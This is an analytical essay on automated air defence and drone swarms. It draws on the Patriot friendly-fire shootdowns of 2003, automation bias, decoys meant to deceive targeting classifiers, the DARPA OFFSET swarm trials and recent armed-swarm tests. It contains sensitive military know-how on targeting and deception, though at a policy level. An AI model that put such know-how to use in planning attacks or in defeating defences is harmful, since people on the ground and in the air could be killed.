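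Cheap interceptors also relieve the pressure on air defences. Molloy reports that Ukrainian forces received about 1,500 a day early in 2026. That is some 45,000 a month, several times the number of long-range drones that Russia launched. Many went to the front, and one hit may take several interceptors, but the supply still weakens the Snake Island Institute's argument that an attacker can almost always send more threats than the defender can afford to stop. The argument remains strong for ballistic missiles. Ukrainian pilots can now also fly interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away, which helps with the shortage of people near the front. Ukraine first confirmed such an interception on the night of 24 March 2026.

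Better sensors also help identify decoys. An interceptor's camera can give a person or a program a close view of the target before the collision. The Alexa Spatium can return for another flight if it engages nothing, so calling off an attack on an apparent decoy uses some time and fuel but not an interceptor. Sound may help too, although Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can't stop them all* reports that some decoys sound like Shaheds as well as look like them.

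Cheap interceptors could nevertheless make automatic fire easier to accept. If an operator has orders to attack every drone and approves a hundred attacks in a night, approval adds little except delay, and a commander might reasonably ask why software shouldn't do it. Since the crews have stopped trying to recognise decoys, the reason for keeping a person involved has to be that they might notice a friendly aircraft, or a drone that is about to fall on a school.

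Édouard Maurin's essay *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) raises the question of whether decoys could also deceive the software that sorts targets. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and later started Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He argues that armies should try to deceive the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as enemy commanders. His main example involves no classifier, only a radio call in January 2025 in which he pretended to be in a trench, and Russian soldiers came out of a bunker to check.

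He acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result" and that not every targeting chain is automated. He also expects a classifier trained on confirmed examples to recognise a familiar decoy. He suggests that the decoy may still use up some of an analyst's attention or the software's capacity, but he calls this a hypothesis too. These admissions are more credible because his company would benefit if decoys worked against software.

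If Maurin's proposal is right, automating the sorting would relieve operators but give attackers a classifier to deceive. In the example of the hundred drones, a decoy that the classifier flagged as a threat 80 per cent of the time would cut the number of interceptors saved on decoys from 28 to eight. The defenders could respond by shooting at everything, if they had enough interceptors, or by retraining the classifier, as the developers of the acoustic network did when Russia changed the sound of its munitions. Neither response requires the software to fire by itself. Ukraine's experience so far suggests that decoys add to the pressure to automate tracking and guidance, but that speed is the stronger reason to automate the decision to fire.

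### Crewed aircraft and falling wreckage

Critics generally worry less about autonomous weapons that destroy drones than about those that attack people. Nobody is aboard a Shahed or a Gerbera, so if software mistakes one for the other, the defenders waste an interceptor or miss a threat, but the interceptor doesn't kill a civilian misidentified as a soldier. The defended area is also usually known in advance, and both drones are military objects whether or not they are armed. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and regulate those that target objects.

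Molloy's recommendations to the Australian government follow similar reasoning. Molloy accepts that a large drone attack may leave too little time for a person to approve each engagement, and proposes that people authorise the mission's limits, the rules of engagement and the target profiles before the system begins to fire. The Harpy's defenders make the same argument from control by class, but the class is easier to justify when it contains only uncrewed aircraft.

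Limiting autonomous attacks to drones is difficult. Ukraine's fighters, helicopters and propeller gunships hunt drones in the same airspace as its interceptors, and identification systems can fail, as they did when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Some interceptors are also designed to be able to attack crewed aircraft. Ukraine's defence ministry says the Alexa Spatium can engage helicopters. Keeping a promise to use such a weapon autonomously only against drones would therefore depend on its software and settings.

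Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, so its crews have had little need to pick out airliners. Other countries may not have that advantage. Some of the Gulf states that sought Ukrainian help against Iranian drones in 2026 have very busy airports. Size and speed are also becoming less reliable ways to tell drones from airliners. Texty reported that the Parodiya decoy's radar echo could make air defences mistake it for something as large as an Il-76 transport plane. Its speed would normally distinguish it, since it flies far slower than a cruising jet, but airliners slow down to land, and Russia's jet drones now fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour. Near an airport, a target profile based on size and speed could therefore fit both a drone and an airliner.

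Even a correct interception can kill people on the ground. One of Molloy's interviewees, who works on Ukrainian drones, said that a Shahed often loses control after a hit, that nobody can predict where it will fall, and that "there is no completely safe way" to stop such threats over a city. According to Texty, helicopter crews reduce the risk by following a drone until it is clear of buildings, then aiming at the engine so that the warhead doesn't explode. An automatic system could store a map of buildings and delay its shot in the same way. Detecting a crowd in a field that the map shows as empty would be harder, and with a jet overhead the operator might not have time to look either.

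## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews with the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Patriot batteries were largely automated, but people supervised them and could stop them from firing. Investigators later worked out what the supervisors saw and how long they had to act, so the incidents are unusually good evidence of what supervision achieves under time pressure.

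The Patriot crews had far fewer targets than Ukraine's crews have on an ordinary night. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for each engagement. The crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but could fire in self-defence at a missile homing in on their radar.

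Patriot crews approve each shot in semi-automatic mode and only supervise in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. It traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, where many more objects are ambiguous, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to have done well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Congress's auditors later credited Patriot with success against no more than four of 47, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a 2004 news report copied on NBC News Clone.

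### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to an air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, it was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that a radar-homing missile was coming directly towards the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide what to do. It sent the object a coded challenge, got no answer and launched an interceptor. The object was an aircraft, and the interceptor killed its pilot and navigator instantly.

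Patriot's software misclassified the descending Tornado as a radar-homing missile because its criteria for hostile missiles were too broad. The software identified these missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the friend-or-foe challenge. Its criteria covered radar-homing missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

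A reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the flight. They concluded that it had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft that could not identify itself.

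The Patriot crew had few other ways to check the symbol. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted identification codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

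The crew could also have waited. According to the board, the Tornado's flight path would soon have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol was right, because the missile would have been aimed at the crew's own radar. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group, says that the Tornado was descending much more steeply than in a normal landing and that the crew expected an impact within seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the board's findings that the aircraft had only begun its descent and had followed the published procedures for speed and height.

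US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes. The procedure that the crew followed as supervisors did not require them to find out anything the software had missed.

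### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Unlike the user of a Harpy, the F-16 pilot had chosen a particular radar to attack, but still mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one.

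### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units tried to give their crews a chance to recheck targets before firing. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White passed near Karbala, in central Iraq, while flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also classified it as one. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too and judged that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

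According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. White radioed that he could see two missiles launch. The missiles destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds and killed him.

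The standby arrangement had added a human step without making clear what that step did. The director thought the decision to fire would still be open after the order, but the system needed nothing more to fire.

Central Command and Hawley disagree about what was on the screens. Central Command says the crews mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says the screens showed a false missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference, and that the interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile until the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18. The accounts could both be right because, according to Ding, when Patriot radars close to one another follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce false missile tracks.

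If that is what happened, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same aircraft only one time in a million, so agreement between them is strong evidence of a missile. But if the two radars together cause the false track, both batteries will report it whenever the fault occurs. The crews needed a different kind of sensor, or information from someone who knew where the Navy's jets were.

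An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because, it said, there was enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight and the reprimand unwarranted. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was justified. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley writes that, luckily, no more missiles came.

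### Watching a system that is usually right

American Patriots carried out 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes. Ding counts three incidents out of 12 engagements because he includes the F-16, although no Patriot fired at it. Yet two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is only about one for every 20,000 sorties.

Both figures are correct. Let *F* be the number of friendly flights, *M* the number of enemy missiles, and *e* the chance that the battery mistakes a friendly flight for a threat and fires. If it also fires at every missile, the share of engagements that hit friends is

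*eF* / (*eF* + *M*)

In 2003 *eF* was 2 and *M* was 9, which gives 18 per cent. With 90 missiles and the same error rate, the share would have been about 2 per cent. Many of the sorties never came within range of a Patriot, so the error rate for the aircraft that crews tracked must have been higher than one in 20,000. Even a very small error rate will lead to deaths when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

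Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. An operator with this bias stops looking for signs that the system is wrong and accepts whatever it recommends. The bias is easy to acquire because the system is right day after day, and each check that confirms its answer makes the next one seem less necessary.

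Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley does not think discipline can solve this. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. Someone who has only been monitoring also needs time to work out what is happening before stepping in, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to do both.

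Operators also lose skill when software judges tracks for them, because they get less practice. The Army made this worse after 1991 by cutting training and putting less experienced people in the crews. Patriot training consisted largely of set drills, which soldiers could pass without ever dealing with a confusing track. Army tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this, so crews had little basis for knowing when to doubt a classification.

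Hawley had described many of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. He says that a member of the Army's investigating team read it after the war and told him it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has a stake in this claim, but the paper at least shows that he did not invent his explanation afterwards to fit the shootdowns.

### Iran Air 655

The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988. They misread correct data from the ship's Aegis system about the Iranian airliner, whereas the Patriot crews accepted an incorrect classification from their system. Telling operators to trust the system more might have saved the airliner, but it contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

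Ding argues that the people on the *Vincennes* also had a poor display. It showed the airliner's altitude but had no indicator of whether it was rising or falling. During a fight, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost the argument.

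The crew may also have looked up the wrong aircraft. According to one reconstruction that Ding reports, the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data on the Navy aircraft's descent. If so, it was reasonable for the crew to think the airliner was descending, even though the records were correct.

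About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. That was roughly four times as long as the Tornado crew had, but still too little time to make sense of a confusing display.

### A low standard, or faults that can be mended?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts examined 28 air defence systems and concluded that decades of developing, testing and using them have gradually reduced human control over particular uses of force. They argue that this sets a bad precedent for what counts as meaningful human control. If states already accept a person at a Patriot console as sufficient, they can accept the same arrangement for other weapons.

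Hawley, an Army insider, supports much of this. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", but he says nobody has clearly defined the term. In practice, officials have accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its settings.

Patriot's defenders reply that it saved lives and that engineers and trainers can fix its faults. The Defense Science Board called its missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles it engaged killed anyone or did any damage. Failing to stop a missile can do far more harm than losing an aircraft. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software caused the failure, and specialists had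 already written a correction for it.

Many of the causes the British board listed also look repairable. The officer who reviewed its findings recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification equipment, more shared information and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, the system cannot engage a track until an operator gives explicit consent, which, unlike an order to ready the launchers, has only one meaning.

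Changes to training have been less convincing. Crews now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training times had not grown substantially and that soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

More sceptical crews would also stop some correct engagements. Suppose the crews of 2003 had been sceptical enough to stop half of the wrong engagements, but had also stopped one in ten of the right ones. Over the 11 engagements, they would on average have saved one aircraft and let 0.9 missiles through. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on where the missiles landed. A crew needs better information to reduce both kinds of error at once.

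Bode and Watts have the stronger case about the standard, since an operator with no independent evidence and one minute to act controls very little. Their case about the results is weaker, because the failures they studied cannot show how often operators correctly held fire. A shot that nobody takes seldom leads to an inquiry. More human involvement also would not suit every attack. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees that a saturation attack could overwhelm operators, and US policy makes an exception for such attacks.

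### Mistaken shootdowns since 2024

In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18. A Navy investigation found that the crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile, much as the Patriot crews had in 2003. Both aviators ejected and survived.

The worst recent case happened a few days later. Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were engaging Ukrainian drones. The airliner was damaged in the air, crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that two Russian air defence missiles had exploded near it. He did not make clear whether the missile crew had mistaken the airliner for a drone or had fired at a drone close to it. Either way, civil flights were still using an airport under drone attack, a danger that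 Ukraine has avoided by closing its airspace.

Three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the US Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. About a month later, one of the pilots was shot down again, over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

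On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 was shot down by another American aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iran launched drones and missiles towards ships and US forces. The pilot ejected safely. Toropin reports that the military was still investigating when the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Nobody can fairly blame automation for this loss until the investigators publish their findings, but it shows that aircraft, as well as ground batteries like Patriot, can shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake.

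### How decoys make the problem worse

Any air defence has to balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Patriot's broad criteria for identifying radar-homing missiles made it unlikely to miss one, but more likely to mistake a Tornado for one. Narrower criteria would have protected the Tornado but might have let an unfamiliar missile through.

A crew can avoid part of this trade-off by using broad criteria and then checking each contact the software flags, but decoys take away the time for those checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software flags ten missiles and two friendly aircraft in a ten-minute raid, and that each check takes 30 seconds and is always right. Without decoys, the crew can check all 12 contacts in six minutes, shoot at the missiles and spare the aircraft.

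Adding 40 decoys that the software also flags brings the total to 52 contacts, of which the crew can check only 20. If the crew checks contacts in random order and fires at the 32 it has not checked, it will hit an average of 1.2 friendly aircraft. If it holds fire on those 32, an average of 6.2 missiles will get through.

| | No decoys | 40 decoys, fire at unchecked contacts | 40 decoys, hold fire on unchecked contacts |
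|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contacts flagged | 12 | 52 | 52 |
| Contacts checked | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Friendly aircraft hit | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Missiles let through | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |

The table assumes that the battery has enough interceptors and that each one hits. A commander who expects a missile to kill 28 soldiers, as the one at Dhahran did, will probably choose to fire. Sorting drones in Ukraine involved a similar choice, but a wrong shot there mostly wasted an interceptor, while here it can kill a pilot.

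Decoys may also strengthen automation bias. Without them, one flagged contact in six is friendly, so a crew that checks will regularly find a mistake. With 40 decoys, only one in 26 is friendly, so the crew can check many contacts in a row without finding a friendly aircraft, and may well conclude that checking is pointless.

The safe corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended would help, because a crew could leave alone any contacts inside them and spend its time on the rest. But an enemy who learned where a corridor ran could send drones along it, and the crew would then have to check contacts inside it too.

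## Can one person control a swarm? Trials and first combat use

The Patriot crews of 2003 struggled to supervise one weapon system. From 2017 to 2021, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), in which one person supervised about a hundred small robots, some of them simulated. Its eventual goal, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, was for one pilot to direct 250 drones through a mock city. The commanders could usually keep up, but mainly because software chose the robots and their routes, and because recognising a target took no judgement.

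### The OFFSET experiments

The final field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Raytheon BBN led one of the two teams and Northrop Grumman led the other. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding the Raytheon team's robots. Both commanders had helped develop the system and practised with it every week. The researchers belonged to the same team, so they were assessing their own work.

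The robots were quadcopters and wheeled vehicles costing $750 to $3,900 each. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model, and could not see the real robots. Before a mission, the team wrote a plan in phases. The commander started each phase with a virtual button and added orders, called tactics, as information came in. A typical tactic was to survey the outside of a building. The commander could name particular robots, name a group, or let software pick suitable robots nearby, and each robot then worked out its own route. Control therefore meant assigning jobs to groups, and the commander seldom dealt with a single vehicle unless something went wrong.

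Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for enemy fighters, civilians and bombs. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up what it meant, so a robot might miss a civilian but was unlikely to mistake one for a fighter. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real people and objects, with the errors that involves, could add to the workload. They also report that live video had been little use in earlier exercises, because the pictures were poor and the network had limited capacity. The commander therefore had little chance to judge a target independently by sight.

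To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds software turned these into a score, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, four of them with simulated robots only, the researchers obtained 12,181 usable scores, of which 377 showed overload. That is 3.1 per cent, or about half an hour in 17 hours. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal scores instead of the total.)

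This figure is only a rough guide. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average for visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. One of the commanders considered vision the largest part of the job, so this substitution could hide overload. Stress could also raise the heart rate and be mistaken for overload. Overload was most frequent when important visitors came to watch, at 16 per cent of scores in the first 35 minutes of that shift and under 5 per cent afterwards. The commander was launching as many robots as possible and reported very high stress, so extra work and nerves probably both contributed.

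The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened while the network was failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to just 30 simulated vehicles, so the number of robots doesn't explain it. Another time, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said later. The same commander felt "red lined" when picking each vehicle by hand, because the software might otherwise have launched real robots near the safety crew instead of simulated ones.

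In the trials popularly described as one person controlling a hundred robots, some of the robots were simulated and other people helped run the swarm. On the visitors' day the commander deployed 74 real robots in the first 35 minutes, and reached 103 only after the team had added 30 simulated ones. The team's largest group, 140 real robots and 50 simulated ones, had two commanders. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and kept the network running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, lists five roles, and in that team the "swarm commander" planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm.

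Adams and colleagues nevertheless answer the question in their title with "Yes!" They have good evidence that one person can move a swarm of robots around a town, but much weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody had to decide whether a tag was really an enemy.

### How many robots can one person handle?

Researchers call this number the fan-out, and estimating it takes two figures. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *I*, is how long a person needs to set it going again. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to *N*/*I* others, so

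fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1

If a robot needs ten seconds of attention and can then work alone for 60 seconds, one person can handle seven. With eight, each robot would wait 70 seconds for its next turn, ten seconds longer than it can work alone.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) presents this as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently, but drones in a swarm depend on one another. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) points out that extra robots stop helping once the person is overloaded or the space is too crowded. Crowding was a problem at Fort Campbell, where dozens of robots launched together and many blocked one another's way.

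The two most common versions of the estimate also tend to be too high, as *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found. They confuse how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator believes it can. On that reasoning, an operator who trusts the robot in the example for only 30 seconds will handle four robots, not seven. One who trusts it for two minutes may take on more than seven, but will find some of them already in trouble.

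Sudden increases in the number of drones also cause difficulty. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Small changes in number from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but viewers did worse after an increase of eight or more. They only watched the drones, so the experiment can't show how well they would have given orders. Hunt and colleagues also warn against a universal figure for how many robots one person can manage, because the number varies too much with the task and the display.

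Under the fan-out formula, a person who spends ten seconds on each robot can control 100 of them only if every robot can work alone for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes. The OFFSET teams avoided this by giving orders to groups. An order to 20 robots need not take much longer than an order to one, so one person can move 100 robots with five orders.

Grouping drones does not save time when a person has to check each target, because 20 targets proposed by one group may be 20 different vehicles beside 20 different houses. If 100 drones each propose one target and the operator spends ten seconds on each, the checks take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A drone flying at the Harpy's top speed would cover 51 kilometres in that time.

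Spreading the proposals over time helps less than it might seem. Suppose each drone proposes a target once every ten minutes on average, at random moments. Sixty drones would then fill all of the operator's time, but delays would build up well before that. If each check takes *s* seconds and the operator is busy for a share *ρ* of the time, the average wait before a check begins is

*ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

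The wait for the operator is five seconds with 30 drones, 45 seconds with 54 and 95 seconds with 57. A swarm attacking an air defence site would be harder to handle, because its drones would arrive together and propose their targets at almost the same time. An operator with a growing queue also has a strong incentive to approve targets without checking them, which invites the same automation bias that affected the Patriot crews.

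### From experiments to attacks

Since OFFSET ended, Ukraine has used coordinated drones in combat and the Pentagon has begun testing armed ones, both in much smaller groups than those at Fort Campbell. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, urge NATO to catch up with Ukraine, which they say already uses swarm systems. But Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words in the war.

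| Case | Drones | Who chose the target | Last reported human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer software in Ukraine | Usually 3 | The operator or the drones; the descriptions conflict | Ordering the attack |
| Auterion in Florida, January 2026 | 3 | The operator set the objectives | Authorising force |
| Auterion in Maryland, 2026 | 5 | The operator | Pressing a button 200 metres from the target |
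| Swedish trial, 2026 | 1 | The drone | Drawing a map |
| L3Harris and Shield AI, 2026 | A group | Nobody, as there was no attack | None needed for the change of route |

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes the best-documented system used in combat. To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, quotes a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times. He usually flew three drones with it. His account independently confirms that the system works in combat, but the description of who chooses the target comes from Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko.

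Kupriienko's account leaves unclear whether the operator orders the attack before or after the drones find a target. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), he said that the operator marks a search area and commands the drones to attack once the target is located. One drone then scouts, identifies the target and plots a route, while the others decide when to release their bombs. If the operator gives the order in advance, the drones select the target and the system is an autonomous weapon, but if the operator first sees what they have found, a person is approving the attack. Kupriienko also said "You set the target and the drones do the rest", which fits the second reading better.

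Such systems appeal to Ukraine mainly because they need fewer people. Swarmer's software reduces the crew for an attack from nine to three. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that another Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, assigns a single operator to a raid by five bomber drones for the same reason.

Ukraine also uses group control to deliver supplies to soldiers. *Multi-drone control* (2026), by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes how an operator marks an area, software plans routes for the whole group, and the drones fly there without satellite navigation. The operator takes over manually for the last few minutes. An attack drone, by contrast, may have lost its link to the operator by the time it reaches its target.

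The drone software company Auterion has demonstrated an attack in which a person stays involved until the last 200 metres. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report, describes the demonstration, which the reporter watched on a farm in Maryland. Five quadcopters flew towards an old British tank. The operator marked five spots on the tank in a picture from the lead drone's camera, then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones flew the rest of the way by themselves and hit the tank with chalk instead of explosives. They would have followed the tank if it had moved.

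The operator in Maryland chose the tank and the part of it that each drone would hit. If the drones flew at 20 metres a second, the operator lost control ten seconds before impact. A pilot who fires a HARM at a radar can lose control minutes before it hits, so the operator of these five drones could change course later than the user of an ordinary missile.

Auterion had already carried out a live-fire test against inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding, Florida, in January. The company says that one operator commanded three drones, which destroyed three targets, and that no company had done this before with small, expendable systems. The Pentagon released video of the test. According to Army Recognition's *Auterion conducts first U.S. kinetic drone swarm strike controlled by single operator*, the operator defined the objectives and authorised force, and software handled the navigation, formation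 and final approach.

Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with its technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with automatic target recognition. These are company figures, and a representative of Ukraine's armed forces would not comment. The drones operate individually, not as a swarm. Meier says a human commander always checks the target before a drone strikes, but that the technology could already strike without that check. He regards whether to require the check as a political choice and doesn't want to take part in the debate.

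The Pentagon is testing Auterion and 26 other competitors in a programme called Swarm Forge. In a June 2026 trial, drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some flagged white Chevrolet pickups outside the permitted zone as targets. An official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. The human commanders prevented a mistake by refusing the targets. The official called this arrangement "on the loop", a term usually reserved for a person who can only veto, but also said that a commander confirms the choice of target.

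Sweden has gone further with a single drone. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone selected and bombed its target but relied on a map that people had drawn. Because the test used only one drone, it is relevant to who chooses the target but not to whether one person can control a swarm.

L3Harris and Shield AI tested the reverse, a coordinated group of drones that attacked nothing. During the flight test, one drone detected an unknown signal, identified it and shared the information. Software then sent the other drones around the danger without waiting for a command from the ground. This account comes from the Russian technology site SecurityLab, which reported the test in July 2026 based on the companies' own announcement. If it is accurate, nobody lost control over a target, but the same shared detection could just as easily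 send armed drones towards a radar.

After Iran shot down an American F-15E in 2026, its pilot reportedly described a "jellyfish" of large drones with smaller ones hanging below, all moving like a single organism. In *What Is A 'Jellyfish' Drone Swarm*, Butson (2026) notes that the pilot had suffered a concussion while ejecting and that intelligence officials disagree about what he saw. Many drones can fly together, as the Pentagon showed in 2016 when it released 103 small ones from three fighters and they organised themselves in flight. But one injured witness's account is too little evidence that Iran has such a weapon, let alone one that chooses its own targets.

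### What is different about a swarm

Engineers can know exactly what each drone will do and still be surprised by how the group behaves. The simulated drones in Hunt and colleagues' clips moved by a standard method called boids, in which each drone reacts only to its neighbours, matching their direction and staying near them without getting too close. A flock forms even though no rule describes it. The blocked robots at Fort Campbell are another example, since each had planned a reasonable route of its own.

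Thorough tests of one drone therefore can't establish how a swarm will behave. Suppose each drone has a 1 per cent chance per mission of mistaking a harmless transmitter for an enemy radar, and that one report is enough to send the whole group to attack. The chance of at least one false attack is

1 − 0.99^*n*

for *n* drones, which comes to 18 per cent for 20 drones and 63 per cent for 100. If the software waits for two drones to report a radar, the figure for 20 drones drops below 2 per cent. This assumes that their errors are independent. A convincing decoy would probably deceive both drones, much as one fault may have misled two Patriot batteries in 2003.

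Engineers can look for such effects in simulation, as the Raytheon team did when it checked for congestion among its robots. But an opponent trying to confuse the swarm will create situations the engineers did not think to simulate.

Lost communications are a second difficulty. If a recall order has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each of ten drones, and the chances are independent, all ten will receive it only 35 per cent of the time. Drones that relay messages to each other would improve the odds, but a jammer strong enough to block the order to one drone may well block it to its neighbours.

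Someone has to decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses contact. It can fly home, but then a defender can stop the attack with a jammer. It can continue to a target a person has already chosen, as Auterion's drones did over the last 200 metres. Or it can keep searching and attack whatever fits its target profile, in which case jamming removes the human supervisor without disabling the weapon.

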